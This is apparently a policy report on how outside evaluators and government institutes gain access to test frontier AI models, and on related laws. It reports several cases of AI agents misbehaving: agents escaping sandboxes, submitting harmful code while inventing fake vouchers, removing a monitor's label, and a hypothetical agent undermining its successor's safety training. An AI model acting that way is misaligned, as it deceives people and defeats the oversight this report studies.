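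The developer can define the subject of an assessment narrowly or leave it to the evaluator. Apollo is to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Claims like these are useful because they are specific enough to turn out false, but they also leave gaps. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and set periods. If Apollo comes across an unrelated danger, it falls outside the assignment.

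METR has more freedom at OpenAI, where it sets the priorities and decides what to search for within the agreed access. The first phase covers only one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind so far. METR's scope is wider at Anthropic, where it can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that an embedded assessment cover at least how the developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's four agreements, as ITPro describes them, concentrate on alignment and monitoring. None focuses mainly on internal agents' permissions, even though the Hugging Face break-in began when agents escaped their sandboxes.

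### Time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between fixed-length, flexible-length, and continuous assessments. They prefer continuous assessment because a developer's internal systems change all the time and because it lets an evaluator check whether a fix still works. They also want targeted investigations after serious incidents.

In March METR's employee spent about 15 working days at Anthropic. The three Hugging Face investigators spent six days each on site, 18 in total, and the two researchers in the summer pilot had at most 32 days between them. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days at OpenAI, nearly eight times as much as the three earlier assessments combined. This is a large improvement, and OpenAI's critics rarely mention it.

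Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that METR's six people can audit Anthropic, even with employee-level access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. Krell replies, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established process. He also expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access brings.

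The developer also usually decides when an assessment happens. In a report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. Charnock and colleagues also list unannounced assessments, which evaluators start when they choose. Evaluators who already work on site need these less, because the company can't prepare for inspection every day.

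### Systems and staff

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give evaluators whatever they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that developers explain any refusal. The standard of comparison is what an employee who does similar risk assessments, or a senior alignment researcher, would get.

Anthropic's agreement with METR gives it roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code and datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including reasoning traces where available. Apollo can also query intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it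 is unfavourable.

That last promise is hard to enforce. Information that embarrasses a developer is often commercially sensitive too, and an evaluator who can't see the information can't easily tell why OpenAI withheld it. The promise would be more credible if a third party, such as a lawyer acceptable to both sides, could review the withheld material.

The two companies differ most over contact with staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At OpenAI, Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If an unapproved employee contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

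Such a list helps protect trade secrets, but it also makes it harder to hear from people the company did not think of or would prefer the evaluators not to meet. METR had good reason to ask for private interviews, since staff are more likely to describe a problem frankly if their manager won't find out who mentioned it.

### Security, pay and moving to a rival

Both companies have required on-site evaluators to use company devices, but when evaluators work remotely, a developer depends on their own security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the organisation's precautions, which include allowing logins only from approved devices and limiting researchers to transcripts from models they are authorised to see. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's API keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached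 no sensitive information.

METR and Transluce take no money from the companies, while Anthropic pays Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty.

To stop leaks, the companies have also discussed having their own employees observe the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would be a burden for small organisations. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the rule applied to individuals, METR would need two separate teams. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work at both companies at once, and nobody at METR could compare them from the inside.

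A cooling-off period protects a developer's secrets by making evaluators wait before they join a competitor. US audit law makes senior audit staff wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client, so that they are less likely to go easy on a future employer. An access agreement needs both kinds of rule, but a developer has a commercial interest only in the one that protects its secrets.

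### Review, redaction and escalation

Developers normally read an evaluator's draft before it is published. Charnock and colleagues think this is reasonable if the developer checks facts and can redact a narrow range of sensitive information. The evaluator should control everything else and should tell readers whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. If the two still disagree, the developer can publish a reply.

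METR regularly tells readers about material withheld from publication. In its assessment of four companies in February and March 2026, it said that, except where noted, none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted text and could judge the scope of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons given for them. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of these omissions affected the conclusions.

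Under the October agreement, Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Both evaluators can therefore object in public, but the developer's redaction stands. An arbitrator who could read the disputed passage might sometimes overturn the redaction.

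The categories were also broader than they first looked. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as examples. A month later, Anthropic made its large redactions to METR's assessment of research acceleration because, it said, the evidence could help other developers. That may well be true, and it might even be a good safety argument, but a developer can use the same reason to redact almost any detailed evidence about how it works, however narrow the categories sound.

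Publication is also slow. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, but an evaluator who finds that a monitor has stopped working can't wait that long. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior safety employee formally accountable for dealing with the findings. They want serious concerns that remain unresolved to go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In time, they want the worst cases to go to a government body if all else fails.

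Coverage of the autumn agreements has focused on publication rather than on whether evaluators can reach the board. An evaluator who cannot take an urgent concern to the board depends on the staff who run the system, and those staff may be the least willing to hear that it is broken.

### One finding under two contracts

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator over lunch that an internal AI agent tried to weaken the safety training of its successor. The engineer's team stopped the attempt but never filed an incident report.

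At Anthropic, the evaluator works for METR. Anthropic has encouraged the engineer to speak to her as he would to a colleague, so he breaks no rule by talking to her. She can look for records of the episode in the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, and ask other people about it. METR then decides what to write. Anthropic can't veto a finding about an incident or about its own practices, but it can redact details that fall into the agreed categories, and METR can object in public. Readers probably learn that an agent tried to interfere with its successor and that nobody reported it, though they may not see much of the evidence.

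At OpenAI, if an engineer who isn't on the approved list approaches an Apollo evaluator, she has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. The engineer may well decide to drop the subject.

If he is on the list, they can talk. What he says contradicts Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, but Apollo can pursue it only if the agreement covers the agent's model and the date. Apollo must then either get an attestation, OpenAI's formal confirmation of something an evaluator learned informally, or establish the fact independently. It can ask for the agent's logs, but OpenAI may withhold them for security or intellectual property reasons.

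Apollo can publish the finding if it has either an attestation or the logs, though possibly with less evidence than it would like. If it has neither, it can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that Apollo had asked about something and received no confirmation, but they would probably not find out that an agent had tried to sabotage its successor.

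The attestation clause gives OpenAI a say over whether an engineer's lunchtime remark appears in a public report at all. The clause has a sensible purpose, because the engineer may have misunderstood what happened and his remark shouldn't be reported as established fact. But Apollo could deal with that by checking the story or attributing it to one unnamed employee.

Evaluators have published unfavourable findings before. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. This is evidence that a developer will tolerate public criticism from an evaluator it has chosen. It is an easier case than the engineer's story, though, because METR was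 criticising an argument in Anthropic's own report and didn't need an employee to reveal anything.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

When OpenAI announced its four agreements, several safety researchers compared them with what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

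OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and they can use a process to get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

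Ahmad's description seems fair about access to systems. Few outsiders have ever been able to query intermediate versions of an unreleased model or read its training data. But Altman promised employee-like access, and the standard Charnock and colleagues use is the access of an employee who assesses similar risks. An OpenAI employee in that job presumably doesn't need the company's permission to hear about a problem from a colleague, so Apollo's terms fall short of the promise.

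The number of evaluators probably explains the difference. OpenAI brought in four organisations at once, and each additional group with free access to staff makes a leak more likely. The lack of standards doesn't explain it, because Anthropic had none to follow either when it told its staff, a month earlier, to treat METR's team much like colleagues. OpenAI could reasonably have started with fewer evaluators on better terms.

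Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but should also be clear that they don't meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the voluntary White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He hopes the pilot will be a step towards the fuller version.

More published work is available from Anthropic's evaluators. METR published reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, in addition to its assessment of research acceleration. When OpenAI announced its agreements, its assessors had not yet published their reports. The first real test of the attestation clause will be whether Apollo has to tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

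## Government institutes that test by agreement

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research see models before release, and several developers also give early access to UK AISI and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department. The American centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

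Both institutes can call on weapons scientists and work with classified information, which METR can't. But they are also exposed to politics. In 2026 the White House stopped the American institute from publishing its findings, and later asked American companies to keep new models from the British one.

### How a voluntary test runs

A developer and an institute first sign a memorandum of understanding. The US AI Safety Institute signed its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. They set out how it would get major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses the institute.)

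The developer then provides a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers vary a lot in what else they provide. In May 2026, Rozen and Godoy of Reuters compared what the companies had said. OpenAI was working with CAISI on a version of its latest model for defensive cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind promised its proprietary models and data. Microsoft planned to build shared datasets and testing procedures but didn't specify which models it would provide. Anthropic had already given CAISI documents on known vulnerabilities and on how its safeguards worked.

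CAISI's tests concentrated on what it called "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks on American infrastructure and help with chemical or biological weapons. No single agency employs specialists in all of these, so in November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the Defense Department with its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests, and run joint exercises in which they play the attacker.

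Specialists from these agencies can join an evaluation or comment on it through the taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This is probably the institute's biggest advantage over a private evaluator, because judging whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is correct requires knowing the right answer, which is likely to be secret.

After the tests, the institute privately tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to fix. The decision whether to publish the findings comes later. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

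### What the tests changed

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two previously unknown vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of that computer for the session. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but found after more work that they weren't. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

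UK AISI spent several months of 2025 testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with meetings about once a week. It wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI repaired parts of the product, changed how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its filters. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, anyone trying to develop an attack that worked on every part of the system would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they succeeded.

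Both institutes also tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that one attack led the company to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones.

Both developers gave the institutes far more access than ordinary users get, including to prototype safeguards and models without the usual protections. OpenAI also turned off its account-banning system during the tests. This helped the testers find flaws that a real attacker would have struggled to find, so the number of flaws they found is a poor measure of how exposed the public was.

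These are the companies' own accounts, and neither company said how many findings it had left unfixed. But NIST (2025) and the AI Security Institute both referred readers to them, which they would probably not have done if the accounts were badly wrong. The accounts are good evidence that government testers can improve safeguards against misuse, but much weaker evidence that the testers can influence whether a model is released, since neither company described cancelling or postponing a release because of the tests.

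UK AISI says it does this work to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure. An institute can do the second job well in complete secrecy, because a developer can fix a flaw without the public hearing of it.

### What an institute can't do

The agreements give neither institute the power to stop a release. If CAISI found a serious flaw just before a launch, it could warn the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer could still launch.

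In June 2026, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports. That same month, the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight*. So the US government can restrict models, but officials outside CAISI make those decisions, and CAISI can at most supply the evidence.

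Institutes also can't insist on enough time to test. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly had 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the minimum of 20 that private evaluators often ask for. But 30 days is the upper limit, so a developer could offer only three and still be within the framework.

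### The first renaming

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI. He said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He made CAISI the AI industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial systems.

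According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI kept testing models after the change and published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The change could have ended serious testing, because a government body that is supposed to be friendly to the industry might not look very hard for faults in its products.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not specify which terms had changed. CAISI now had agreements with five leading American developers, which gave it wider formal access than its predecessor had.

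Its leadership was much less stable. In April the White House pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director as well, according to the same article.

The renaming alone is therefore weak evidence that CAISI lost its independence. Its stated purpose changed a lot, but it continued testing and at least some publishing. The events of June 2026 were more serious.

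### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal was the first to report, citing people familiar with the matter, that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented Trump's executive order. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. White House officials had also told it to remove its announcement of the May agreements. Hindustan Times carries the full Journal story, by Amrith Ramkumar, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

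The halt had a reasonable security justification. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos had become able to carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed report on what a model can break into could help an attacker choose a tool and a target. The executive order also created a classified process to assess the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office explains that the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to run it, and that the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. While the agencies set up that process, it made some sense to stop a civilian centre from publishing results that the NSA might want to classify.

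But the halt went further than this argument justifies. It covered CAISI's model assessments in general, although officials could have removed the sensitive parts and published the rest. The May announcement contained no test results, only the companies' names and a general description of the agreements, so it is hard to see how taking it down protected anyone from a cyberattack.

The main alternative explanation for the halt is political control. Some officials saw it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, according to the Journal. Others were annoyed that the executive order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memorandum from about the same time mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI. The new arrangement also relied on a weakened agency, CISA, whose staff the administration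 had cut by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

The halt seems to stem at least partly from a dispute over authority, and the Journal did not identify a finding that the White House wanted to suppress. But a halt that officials order for bureaucratic reasons still keeps embarrassing findings from the public, much as deliberate suppression would.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. Other people in and around the government took different sides:

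- David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow down deployment, whichever agency ran it.
- OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. In OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company proposed that the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems, as part of a single national regime.
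- Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, on 26 June. He supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

OpenAI had reason to campaign for a stronger CAISI, which had found real flaws in its products and kept quiet until they were fixed. A developer also has an interest in dealing with one federal tester that can't block a release instead of many states that might try to. OpenAI's support suggests that CAISI was competent, but it doesn't show that CAISI was tough.

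Budd had the stronger argument. He noted that CAISI's public reports help outside researchers, and that its work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. The government can leave dangerous details out of the reports, as evaluators routinely do. The security argument also weakens the longer the halt lasts, because officials had presented the halt as a pause while they put the order into effect. In August, Congress started asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the centre still wasn't publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026).

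A company has still published some related work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, developed with the centre under an agreement announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject, and the questions have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale ran them on roughly 30 leading models and found that the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. This research is useful, but it doesn't replace an official judgement on a model that is about to go on sale.

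### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the story also said that Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. If that is right, Cairncross already had a part in running CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

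AP followed with a story on 8 November. Two former government officials told it that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

CAISI, which AP calls an independent division of the Commerce Department, was only ever as independent as the officials in charge allowed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could rename it, give it new directives and invite White House officials to help run it.

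A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why CAISSI's leaders should be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. That is plausible, because the president's advisers should hear quickly if testers discover that a model can attack power stations, and a small unit inside a standards agency may struggle to get their attention. CAISSI also has only $10 million a year and no permanent director. Some people told AP that being nearer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

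Critics of the move worry that officials could alter or play down CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center also objects that the administration treats AI safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, which pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He thinks decisions of such public importance "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

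The informal reporting line makes this worse. Suppose a CAISI scientist writes in a draft that a model is dangerous, and a White House aide phones to ask for milder wording. There may be no record of the call, whereas a formal reporting line might at least include a rule about who can change a finding. While CAISI isn't publishing, nobody outside it can compare the draft with the final version.

None of this shows that an official has changed a finding. But a government agency can advise the president and also inform the public. US car safety regulators, for example, crash-test vehicles, publish the results and set national standards. The official explanation would be much more convincing if CAISSI started publishing again. So far it has moved closer to the White House while publishing nothing, which is what one would expect if the critics were right, or if the administration simply preferred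 to keep security work secret.

### How the British institute compares

UK AISI is the obvious comparison, because it does similar work on many of the same models.

| | American centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About £66 million |
| How it gets models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Public findings in 2026 | Halted in June | Continued, including an August report on misbehaviour in tests |
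| Where most developers it tests are based | Its own country | The United States |

AP puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report, says the British government allotted its institute £240 million in 2025. Testers need money because they have to build new tests as quickly as developers build new models, and have to compete with those developers for staff.

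The two institutes' legal positions are much more alike. Like the American centre, UK AISI is part of a government and gets models only because developers agree to provide them. British ministers also changed its name in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. Toh made much the same complaint about the American centre.

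UK AISI hasn't always been easy for elected politicians to question. In September, the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away.

The AI Security Institute has published far more about what it finds, however. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests. Every system the institute had tested could be bypassed in some way, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The report also showed that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

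In August 2026 UK AISI reported that it had run 122 cybersecurity tests and found 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of them. Seventeen of the 19 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to a genuine open-source project, then invented several people to vouch for it to the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

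UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and it said that the tests did not reflect commercial use. The agents took no unauthorised actions in 112 of the 122 runs. The tests show that agents can go well beyond their instructions under these conditions, but they don't measure how often a customer's agent would do so.

The report was also awkward for the institute, because its own test had let an agent interfere with a real project. The institute's decision to publish this is some evidence of its independence.

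### Did publishing cost UK AISI its access?

A few weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Readers might naturally suspect that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its report.

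The only evidence for this is the timing, and there are other explanations. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. In June the US government had temporarily restricted foreign access to the previous version. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

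A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*). The US government wanted to make sure that American models were secure before sharing them with partners. This is a coherent reason for a delay, and it is unrelated to what UK AISI had published.

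OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, even though the institute had also reported unauthorised actions by OpenAI's models in August. This too counts against the idea that developers in general are punishing the institute for its reports. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a letter in which Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs about both the missing Anthropic model and the Astra tests.

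Even so, the American policy doesn't explain everything. As Ticong points out, Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected US organisations, yet UK AISI was allowed to test it. Anthropic hasn't explained publicly why Mythos 5.1 was different. It may already have been following the White House's request, or it may have become more cautious about outside tests, since it had paused some external cybersecurity evaluations after the summer's incidents. In that case, UK AISI might have lost access because of the test itself, even if it had published nothing.

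The White House lifted the restriction in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph. Narayan then announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list all of them, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

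British officials had lobbied to regain access for testing AI models, though they had no legal right to it. Narayan was confident that the institute could test the new models, but told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

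## What governments demand: legal duties, investigations and voluntary accords

UK AISI relies on developers giving it access voluntarily. Governments that want something firmer can ask developers for a formal promise, pass a law, or investigate. The table compares four instruments, starting with the least binding, and the last is a bill that has not yet become law.

| Instrument | Who lets in whom | What they examine | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the result | Cost of refusal |
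|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies let in an outside auditor or evaluator | Whether controls and monitoring work | The company | A committee of its board | None in law |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories let in qualified outside evaluators | Models that pose a systemic risk | The company | The EU's AI Office, through the company's report | The company must prove that it complies with the AI Act in another way |
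| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Developers of general-purpose models let in the European Commission or its experts | Documents and the model, including source code | The Commission | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The largest US developers let in a licensed verifier | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The company, from a licensed list | The Commerce Department; the public gets a redacted copy | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

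### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also check the monitoring, and an independent board committee will oversee the whole system.

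The board committee is probably the most useful part of the accord for evaluators. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee is to receive the outside evaluators' reports and make sure the problems they find get fixed.

The promise of outside evaluation is weaker than it sounds, because the evaluator is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A monitor can work as its designers intended and still miss something important. For example, an auditor who checked only whether Anthropic's monitor read all the labelled traffic could have missed the problem METR found, that an agent could remove the label.

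The company also chooses the evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. The signatories will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. The evaluator's reports go to the board, and the companies did not promise to publish them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories accepted that turning its steps into law might make sense later.

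### Europe's voluntary code and compulsory powers

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter sets out this duty and two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing reference model. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

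Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since a minor update may not need a full outside evaluation and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the first lets a developer decide for itself that a model is safe enough to need no outside opinion. The second could reward a company for offering deadlines so short or contracts so restrictive that no good evaluator accepts.

The AI Act, the law behind the Code, is much stricter. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can request source code and access through an API or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

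Unlike the private agreements, these powers give the developer no say over who examines it. A company with an annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion for refusing.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets it examine models when it has a reason to, but doesn't set up regular inspections, and the Commission has no general duty to publish what it finds. The Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market. A developer could argue that it doesn't cover models that were never released, such as the experimental ones inside OpenAI that broke into Hugging Face.

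### What American states require

State laws in the US have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. California also requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any, and neither law gives evaluators a right of access. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

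*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed by a member of Fathom, says that such transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires annual audits, though only from 2028.

California's two laws of September 2026, SB 813 on independent verification bodies and AB 1405 on AI auditors, deal more with who does the checking than with who must undergo it. They may matter more once other laws require audits, because a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if no competent auditors are available.

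The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and the White House followed in March 2026 with a proposed national framework. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these moves is a statute. Congress could pass a statute overriding state laws, and the bill closest to passage would also give evaluators the strongest right of access they have had in the United States.

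### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It went to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill as introduced covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and gives the biggest companies the heaviest duties (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

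A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the results.

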